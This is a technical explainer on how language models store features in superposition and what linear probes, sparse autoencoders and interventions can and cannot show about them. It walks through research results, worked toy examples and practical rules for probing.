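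In untrained models, this distance grew almost linearly. In trained models, it stayed nearly flat at first, jumped in the middle and then flattened again. The jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions, and others call them activation plateaus. Moving between two prompts usually crossed only one boundary between regions, while hundreds or thousands of neurons' gates changed sign, so the regions are not simply stretches over which no neuron switches on or off.

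For similar prompts, such as two that differ only in "a cloud of mist" versus "a cloud of dust", Qwen2-0.5B gave a nearly straight line, which Janiak and colleagues interpret as movement within one region. They also saw plateaus in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

A crosstalk filter would produce plateaus, but so would other mechanisms. Halfway between two prompts, the stream contains half of one token's representation and half of another's. A network that classifies its input as one token or the other would show the same jump, whether or not it stores features in superposition. The experiment therefore shows that training makes later layers resistant to small changes, but not that crosstalk is the reason.

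### Are feature directions special?

A filter for superposed features should block mixed, crosstalk-like changes more strongly than changes along a single feature's direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated the stream after an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured the resulting change at the second-to-last layer. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which the median change over 30 prompts crossed a threshold, then did the same for mixtures of two directions.

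Their formula for the effect of a change is an increasing function of

w₁|v₁|^p + w₂|v₂|^p

where v₁ and v₂ are the amounts of change along the two directions and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. At p = 2, an equal mixture of two equally effective directions reaches the threshold at the same total size as either direction alone. At higher p, the mixture has to be larger. As p grows without limit, it has to be 41% larger, because each direction then has its own separate threshold.

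When the exponent p is 2, the formula is quadratic and has at most d independent sensitive directions, so it cannot favour many more than d features over all their mixtures. A filter for superposed features therefore needs p above 2.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared three kinds of candidate feature directions with three controls in Gemma-2-9B. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for directions with the largest effect on later layers. The last column below shows how much larger an equal mixture has to be, calculated from the mean exponent.

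| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra size needed by a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The result for contrastive directions held in five other models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Gradually rotating contrastive directions towards random ones lowered p steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The candidate directions are therefore special to the model in some way, but the effect is small. A filter with a separate threshold for each feature would need mixtures to be 41% larger, rather than 6%.

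Imperfect directions could explain part of the gap. In a small denoising network with known features and fewer neurons than features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions. It dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions whose cosine similarity to the true ones was about 0.8. The comparison is loose because that network has two layers, on/off features and an unusual activation function.

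Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss how plateaus could instead come from a general robustness that models learn for reasons unrelated to superposition. Normal activations might also lie near a curved surface within the full space, and later layers might push any stray activation back towards it without treating individual features separately. A high exponent p doesn't guarantee that a direction is a feature, since a search for the directions with the highest p in preliminary experiments found some that did not behave like features.

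Partial cancellation between the effects of the two directions could also raise p. If their effects on later layers had a cosine of about −0.09, even a linear network would appear to have an exponent of 2.3, because the formula has no term for cancellation. Reversing one direction in each pair would test this, because it would turn cancellation into reinforcement but should not change the proposed filter's response. The controls show no cancellation, but directions with related meanings might behave differently.

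*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) recounts Jack Lindsey's finding that removing a sparse autoencoder feature from the activations affected the model's performance much more than doubling it did. This is also consistent with a filter, since a step function that is flat above its threshold would have this effect. Normalisation could also contribute, because it reduces the effect of strengthening an already strong feature.

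### One direction with opposite effects

Later layers can also change how a direction affects the output. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, added the same vectors to a model's residual stream under different prompts. In the task, the model answers a question about one of two named people with a colour word. The vectors lay along a direction that distinguishes whether the two people have the same attribute or different ones. Shu measured the effect as a shift between two possible answers, adjusted for who had which attribute and which person the question was about.

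In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with "red" and "blue" as the answers, the average effect was +6.5 thousandths of a logit under one way of presenting the question and −1.8 thousandths under another. The model still chose the right word of the two 82% of the time under the second presentation, so it was still doing the task. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect with the same answers was +2.4 thousandths under the first presentation and +2.2 under the second. With "orange" and "purple", it fell from +2.3 thousandths to about zero.

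The direct path along the stream to the logits cannot explain the reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, because its weights are the same for every prompt and normalisation only rescales the stream. The paths through later attention and MLP layers must have changed. The logit lens includes only the direct path, so its reading can have the opposite sign from a direction's total effect.

Shu also found that the contributions of different paths partly cancel. To test this, Shu chose pairs of attention heads using one set of names and weakened their response to the added vectors by 10% on new names. In both models, weakening heads that supported the effect made it smaller, and weakening heads that opposed it made it larger. But cancellation between the main paths was only slightly stronger for the meaningful direction than for random ones, and one of two tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B showed no clear difference. Cancellation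 may therefore be a general property of these networks rather than a way of removing unwanted features.

These effects are tiny and come from two small models, and the reversal comes from 52 pairs of names. The two presentations also differed in wording, length and the position of the question, so the experiment doesn't identify which change reversed the effect. But Shu added the same vectors in both cases, so the reversal shows that the same direction in the stream can have different effects on the answer.

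## What linear probes reveal about superposed features

Researchers often look for a feature in a language model by fitting a linear probe. They label some inputs by whether the feature is present, record the activations on each input, and fit a direction and a constant that predict the label. The fitted direction can differ from the feature's representation direction, so a probe can avoid crosstalk that a readout along the representation direction would pick up. Which crosstalk it avoids depends on the labelled inputs.

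### How the training data shape the probe

If the probe minimises squared error, its direction is

b = C⁻¹c

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations in the training data and c lists the covariance of each coordinate with the label. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, this is the same direction as the best readout S⁻¹aᵢ. In real data, some features are more common than others and some tend to occur together, which changes both C and c. The probe turns away from an overlapping feature that varies a lot in the training data, because its crosstalk would cause many errors. A feature that never varies there has no effect on the direction, however much it overlaps with the target. If a feature usually occurs with the target, the probe can improve its score by reading that feature too. Logistic regression, the more common choice, has no such formula, but its direction also depends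 on which features occur together.

For example, "cat" and "happy" can keep their earlier directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), while a third feature, "rain", has the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Each feature is either 0 or 1. The training data omit the two combinations in which "cat" and "rain" are both 1 and contain the other six equally often. The least-squares probe for "cat" then has the direction (0.53, −0.16) and the constant 0.21.

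| Active features | Activation vector | Probe output | Correct output | In training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0.21 | 0 | Yes |
| happy | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0 | Yes |
| rain | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.23 | 0 | Yes |
| happy and rain | (0, 1.6) | −0.05 | 0 | Yes |
| cat | (1, 0) | 0.74 | 1 | Yes |
| cat and happy | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.93 | 1 | Yes |
| cat and rain | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.29 | 1 | No |
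| all three | (1, 1.6) | 0.48 | 1 | No |

A threshold of 0.5 classifies every training input correctly and both new combinations incorrectly. The negative second coordinate reduces the crosstalk from "happy", but it also makes "rain" lower the output by 0.45. This caused no errors in the training data because "rain" occurred only without "cat".

Adding the missing combinations to the training data would not solve the problem. Any probe that gives "cat" alone a higher output than an empty input must give the first coordinate a positive weight. The vector for "happy" exceeds the vector for "cat and rain" by 0.2 in the first coordinate and equals it in the second, so "happy" always gets the higher output and no threshold can classify both correctly. A nonlinear decoder could, because the eight vectors are all different. The perfect training score shows only that a line separates the six combinations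 in the training data, which is a much weaker property than linear accessibility.

### Variance, ranking and accuracy

How good a probe looks also depends on how researchers score it. Variance explained compares the probe's output with the correct value, so all remaining crosstalk counts as error. AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, is the probability that an input with the feature scores higher than an input without it. It depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy also depends on the threshold. The "cat" probe gets very different results on the three measures.

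| Measure | Six training combinations | All eight combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 75% | 45% |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 100% | 75% |

AUC hardly registers the failure on new combinations, because only one of the 16 pairs of inputs is in the wrong order.

Accuracy and AUC both evaluate a probe by thresholding its output, a nonlinear step that a linear pathway lacks. In the earlier example with 100,000 features, thresholds detected nearly every active feature even though linear readouts explained only 4% of the variance. An MLP neuron can apply such a threshold with its bias and activation function, but an attention head's value and output matrices are linear, so they pass on the score with all its crosstalk. A probe with an AUC near 1 therefore shows that a later neuron could detect the feature, but not that an attention head could pass on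 the feature's value without crosstalk.

Another problem is that a probe can do well on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples even if most of its positive results would be false when the feature is rare. In the earlier example with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, a readout along one feature's direction with a threshold of 0.5 is right on 99.9% of a balanced test set. But if all features are equally common, each is active on just one input in 10,000, so only about one in eight of the inputs above the threshold contains the feature.

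### Held-out combinations with known features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested new combinations of features on synthetic activations with up to 10,000 features. They gave each active feature a random value between 0 and 1, usually with 10 features active, and multiplied the values by a random matrix to produce activations with fewer dimensions than features. The task was to decide whether feature 1 was above 0.5.

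In the training data, whenever feature 1 is active, the other active features come from the first half of the list. When feature 1 is inactive, they come from the whole list. In the test data, feature 1 is always active and the others come from the second half. Features in the second half therefore correspond to "rain": in training they occur only without feature 1, so their presence is evidence that feature 1 is inactive. The paper illustrates the design with three features and the training pairs 1–2 and 2–3, and describes the shortcut as relying on feature 2. But feature 2 is active in both pairs, so the absence of feature 3 would be a better cue.

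They compared the linear probe with sparse autoencoders and per-input sparse inference, two ways of estimating the feature values. Most of their sparse autoencoders use one matrix multiplication and an activation function. Per-input sparse inference, which uses an algorithm called FISTA, is a joint decoder like basis pursuit and solves a new optimisation problem for every input. It needs a dictionary, a list of representation directions. In one version they supplied the true directions, which they call the oracle dictionary, and in another the method learned them from unlabelled activations.

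With the oracle dictionary, per-input inference reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the held-out combinations at every size tested, so the activations still contained the information. With a learned dictionary, it reached 0.92 for up to 500 features, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. In a denser setting, with 100 features in 47 dimensions, it reached 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the probe, once there were at least 1,000 training samples. With thousands of features, dictionary learning failed and the linear probe did better.

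The accuracy figures may combine two effects. Feature 1 is always active in the test inputs, so half of them are positive. The training data also include inputs without feature 1, so a smaller share is positive. This difference alone could make a threshold fitted to the training data wrong for the test data.

With 10,000 features, the linear probe still ranked inputs well by one feature, with an AUC of about 0.93 on held-out combinations, but a full set of such probes estimated the feature values very poorly. The correlation between the estimated and true values, averaged over all features, fell to 0.07. Both figures are about what random directions would give. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 47 dimensions for 100 features, which fits the rule 2k ln(m/k). If the same rule held for 10,000 features, there were about 138 dimensions. The d/m limit would then cap the mean correlation at about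 0.12, and a readout along feature 1's own direction would have an AUC of about 0.96.

Sparse autoencoders did not consistently outperform the linear probe. To find out why, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with per-input inference. This hardly helped, because many of the learned directions were wrong. With 5,000 features, the learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, and the separate dictionary-learning method did no better. One type of autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest values, learned good directions with 100 features but not with 5,000.

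Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on eight text-classification datasets, using activations from two language models.

| Model | Linear probe | Autoencoder | Per-input inference, learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

Per-input inference beat the linear probe by 0.17 percentage points in both models. In Gemma-2-2B, it did better on six of the eight datasets. In Pythia-70M, the lead is about as large as the probe's variation between random seeds. These tests show that the method can run on real activations with 16,384 dictionary directions. They don't test the main claim, because none of the datasets withholds known combinations of features. Building such a dataset from natural text is difficult, since nobody knows all the features that a sentence activates.

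### Simple probes on 113 datasets

In language models, simple probes have been hard to outperform. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They recorded activations from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. Their autoencoder probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines applied logistic regression, principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees or a small MLP to the raw activations.

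Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose a method for each task, because choosing by test score would have favoured whichever group had more methods. They chose first from the baselines alone and then with the autoencoder probes included. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than with the baselines alone. The autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve results with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. When the training labels contained random errors, the autoencoder probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

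In eight tasks with altered inputs, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, logistic regression on raw activations usually generalized better than the autoencoder probe. In a task that involved detecting "living room" in a sentence, one of the chosen autoencoder features responded to mentions of living rooms and another to scientific equipment. Dropping the less relevant features improved the AUC on altered inputs by 0.024 in that task and 0.052 in another. Individual autoencoder features can thus introduce their own accidental correlations.

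These results are compatible with the failure of linear probes on held-out combinations. In both papers, autoencoder features give no reliable advantage over raw activations. Per-input inference with a good dictionary beat linear probes in the synthetic tests, but Kantamneni and colleagues did not try it. Their altered inputs also changed the language or the names, without deliberately pairing features that had not appeared together in the training data. Each of their probes was trained on labels for the single property it had to find. A supervised probe can do this well by cancelling the features that matter in one dataset, even if no linear decoder could recover every feature at once.

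### An autoencoder that corrects its first estimate

Vompa suggests that ordinary autoencoders fail on new combinations because their encoders make a single linear pass followed by an activation function. The proposed alternative, IHT-SAE, refines the estimate in several steps:

1. An ordinary encoder estimates the feature values and keeps the k largest.
2. The decoder reconstructs the activations from them, and the method computes what the reconstruction misses.
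3. It takes the dot product of this remainder with every decoder direction and adjusts all the feature values by a learned multiple of the results.
4. It again keeps the k largest, sets negative values to zero, and returns to step 2.

Like basis pursuit, this procedure can attribute part of a reading to crosstalk from the other features in its current estimate.

Vompa tested the method on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and on the language model Qwen3-4B, keeping 32 features. The table also includes matching pursuit, a rival method that selects one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution. The loss columns show how much each model's prediction loss increases when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

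| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: variance explained | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 70.0% | 0.056 | 99.89% | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 corrections | 75.1% | 0.029 | 99.89% | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 corrections | 75.8% | 0.026 | 99.88% | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 99.90% | 0.041 |

Refinement clearly helped in CLIP. In Qwen3-4B, four corrections made no clear difference and 16 increased the loss, while matching pursuit more than halved the added loss. Vompa attributes this to a few extremely large activations in the language model, which matching pursuit removes first. Such outliers would also explain why variance explained barely changes while the added loss varies threefold, because they account for most of the variance and errors in everything else barely affect that measure.

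The experiment did not test probes or held-out combinations, so it doesn't show that encoding in a single pass causes the failures in the synthetic tests. A new encoder hardly helps an existing dictionary, which suggests that the dictionary causes them instead. Using a better encoder during training might still improve the dictionary, since the two are learned together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested a matching-pursuit autoencoder among others, but found that autoencoders as a group had no consistent advantage over the linear probe.

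### Linear and nonlinear probes

A more direct way to look for features that linear probes miss is to fit a small MLP to the same activations. Recent comparisons on language models mostly find modest gains. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) tested both kinds of probe for mistakes that a model is about to make, and the MLP needed more data to show an advantage. On a dataset with 565 examples, it scored lower than the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another with 15,384, it scored higher in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032 in macro-F1, a measure that gives each class equal weight.

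*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes of whether medical statements are true and found an average AUC gain of 0.037 on facts outside the training set. Only one of 16 combinations of model and writing style had a gain with clearly separate confidence intervals, and that result came from an earlier version of the test. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) found that MLP probes rarely helped much on text that mixes Hindi and English and sometimes did far worse, which it attributes to overfitting on the few examples of the rarer class.

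Whether a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one can also depend on the measure. *MedProb* (2026) studied answers to questions about medical images. For Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing logistic regression with an MLP raised accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6% but lowered macro-F1 from 82.3% to 71.3%, so the MLP performed much worse on at least one class.

An MLP probe can also compute the answer itself. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested whether CLIP's text encoder represents spatial relations in captions. In an early layer, an MLP probe scored 0.214 on a measure of spatial information, well above the linear probe. The same MLP scored 0.218 when given only a list of the caption's words, so its early-layer score is no evidence that CLIP had computed the relation. The risk that a probe computes the answer itself is a common argument for linear probes. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint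 Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses them for this reason, after finding that nonlinear probes raised accuracy but led to the same conclusions about which models and layers represented the rotation.

Small gains from nonlinear probes suggest that a linear classifier can read these properties almost as well as an MLP on familiar kinds of input. They don't show that the model avoids superposition. In the example with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, one feature's linear readout has an AUC above 0.9999, which leaves an MLP almost nothing to improve. A small MLP also differs from a sparse decoder, which uses the directions of all the features to account for crosstalk.

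### When a feature scores low

A linear probe can score low even when the model represents the feature. Superposition is one possible cause. Shi and colleagues point out that when two features share one axis, a nonlinear method can recover a feature accurately even though a linear probe scores low. The probe may also have too little training data, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or token. For example, a model that answers a question about a person may store the relevant fact at the person's name and move it to the last token only in a later layer.

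Concluding that information is absent takes more than one probe. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* provides stronger evidence than a single probe would. At the final position of the caption, neither linear nor MLP probes on any layer matched logistic regression on the caption's words, which scored 0.359. The MLP's early advantage had also disappeared by layer 10. Together with probes at the token that names the relation, these results support the conclusion that the final position loses the information. They don't prove that no decoder could recover it, and they don't cover positions that weren't probed.

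### Readable but unused features

High scores are just as easy to overinterpret, because a network can make a property readable without having any use for it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer of ReLU neurons with random weights makes the AND of every pair of on/off features linearly readable, provided few features are active. The readout for features A and B works as follows:

1. Give a neuron a readout weight of +1 if its input weights for A and B have the same sign, and −1 if they have opposite signs.
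2. If only A is active, the neuron's output doesn't depend on its weight for B. The signs then agree about as often as they disagree, and the contributions cancel on average.
3. If both are active, input weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. The neurons with readout weight +1 therefore have larger outputs on average, and the total is positive.

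With 1,000 neurons and normally distributed weights, we can scale the readout to average 1 when A and B are both active. It then varies by about 0.13 across random networks. When only one is active, it averages 0 and varies by about 0.10. Additional active features add noise. The network is untrained and no later layer reads the result, yet a probe for "A and B" would score almost perfectly. Hänni and colleagues conclude that even a direction explaining 80% of a concept's variance may be weak evidence that the model uses the concept.

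Experiments on a trained model found something similar for XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two features is active. XOR equals A + B − 2(A AND B), so it is linearly readable whenever A, B and their AND are. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) took true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on the residual stream at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B classified the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly, even though this XOR has no obvious use. Other arbitrary pairs of features gave the same result.

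In the comments on the post, one reader tried a different model and combined the Alice label with the sentiment of product reviews. The probes exceeded 90% accuracy on each feature but reached only 75% on the XOR, a score that a linear probe can achieve by computing "A or B". Another commenter reported that in the much smaller Pythia-70M, probes beat 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training. These informal checks suggest that not every model makes every XOR readable.

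Readers also found two problems with the data. The original experiment had 3,000 statements and 5,120 dimensions, so a linear probe could fit almost any labelling of the training set. Splitting a balanced dataset also made the training and test sets dependent. If statements about India were true more often than average in the training set, they had to be true less often in the test set. This dependence explains some accuracies well below 50%, but not the near-perfect scores for XOR. Marks reran the probes on 10,000 inputs as a check.

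The random-weights theorem does not fully explain the XOR result. When Marks shuffled LLaMA-2-13B's weights, probes could still find "Alice" and "not", but probes for their XOR no longer beat the 75% baseline. The theorem assumes a wide layer whose inputs are dominated by a few clean features, which a shuffled language model probably doesn't provide. One commenter instead suggested that trained computations interfere with each other. If the same attention heads help to write A and B, they attend less to A when B is also present, which slightly changes the vector for A. A probe can detect that systematic change, so the XOR would be a by-product of the interference. Nobody in the discussion tested this idea directly.

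Such by-products can mislead a probe for an ordinary feature. If B is absent from all the training data, A and "A XOR B" have identical labels, and the probe may use the directions of both. When B is present, "A XOR B" is the opposite of A, so its direction pushes the probe towards the wrong answer. In the city statements, a truth probe trained on statements starting with "Alice" worked well on those starting with "Bob", but probes transferred less well from statements without "not" to statements with it. This comparison is a small version of the held-out-combination test, run in a real language model. Activations varied much less along the XOR directions than along those for "Alice" and "not", which may be why probes often generalise despite the XOR directions.

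### Control tasks and interventions

Researchers use control tasks to check whether a probe has merely memorised its training data. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which probes modern language models for grammatical information, uses a method that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The method assigns each word form a random label, so that "walked" always has the same arbitrary class, and trains an identical probe on these labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its capacity to memorise. If an MLP probe has lower selectivity than a linear one, its extra capacity is probably not helping it find more grammatical information.

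A control task can't show whether the model uses a feature. The ANDs in a random layer would pass it, because a probe for them generalises to new inputs without memorising anything. Probing a copy of the model with random or shuffled weights is a better check for properties that the architecture makes readable without training.

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature, from its presence in the activations to a full account of the computation. A probe supports only the lowest levels. Testing whether the model uses the feature requires changing it in the activations and measuring the effect on the output. To support a claim of causal use, the change must affect behaviour through the proposed pathway.

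A probe finds a direction for reading a feature, which is often the wrong direction to change. For "cat" and "happy" without "rain", the exact readout for "cat" is b = (1, −0.75). Adding b to the activations raises the reading for "cat" by 1.56 and lowers the reading for "happy" by 0.94. If a text mentions only a cat, deleting the component along b changes its activations from (1, 0) to (0.36, 0.48), which is exactly "happy" at value 0.6. Any change in the model's output could come from the "happy" feature that the deletion introduced.

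Deleting "cat" more cleanly requires both the probe direction b and the representation direction a. If b·a = 1, replacing x with x − (b·x)a removes "cat" and leaves "happy" unchanged. In a real model, researchers have to estimate a, for example from the average difference in activations between prompts meant to differ only in "cat". If "happy" occurs more often in the prompts with "cat", that average will also contain some of "happy".

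The results also need a comparison with changes of the same size in random directions, since any large enough change affects the output. A small change may have no effect even if the model uses the feature, because later layers in trained models dampen small changes. The same direction can also have opposite effects when the prompt is worded differently, so an effect on one type of prompt doesn't establish a general role.

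### Practical rules for probing

The best place to probe is where the component of interest reads the activations. For an MLP neuron, this is the normalised residual stream before that MLP, and AUC or accuracy is a suitable measure because the neuron has an activation function. For information that an attention head moves, the best place is the head's value vector or output, and variance explained is more informative. The unembedding needs no fitted probe because its rows already give the readout directions the model uses. Researchers who try many layers and tokens should choose among them on validation data and report the score on separate test data.

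The test set should contain combinations of features that the training set lacks. For instance, a researcher probing for deception could list properties that often accompany it, such as a hostile tone or a discussion of money, and reserve one pairing, such as deception in a friendly tone, for the test set. Truthful texts in both tones should appear in both sets. The share of deceptive texts should also be the same in both, because a change in the base rate could otherwise look like a failure on new combinations. All versions of the same fact or sentence should be in the same set.

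Each baseline rules out a different explanation for the probe's accuracy. A classifier given only the input's words shows how much of the task can be done without a language model. The same probe on a model with shuffled weights shows what the architecture provides without training, and training the probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise. A well-tuned MLP probe can detect nonlinear information, as long as it is compared with the same baselines. For rare features, the report should also state what fraction of the inputs above the threshold contain the feature when it occurs at its natural frequency in the data.

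The claim should then match the evidence.

| Evidence | What a researcher can claim |
|---|---|
| High AUC or accuracy on familiar combinations | A linear score with a threshold can detect the feature on inputs of this kind |
| Equally high score on held-out combinations | The readout doesn't depend on the co-occurrences tested |
| High variance explained | A linear readout recovers the feature's value on inputs of this kind |
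| Score well above the word-only and shuffled-weight baselines | The trained model has made the property easier to read than the words or the architecture alone would |
| An intervention on the feature changes the output as predicted, and controls don't | The model uses the feature on these prompts |
| Low linear score | This readout fails at this layer and position, but the feature may still be present |
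| Low scores for strong nonlinear decoders too, below the word-only baseline | The information is probably missing or very hard to recover at the positions tested |
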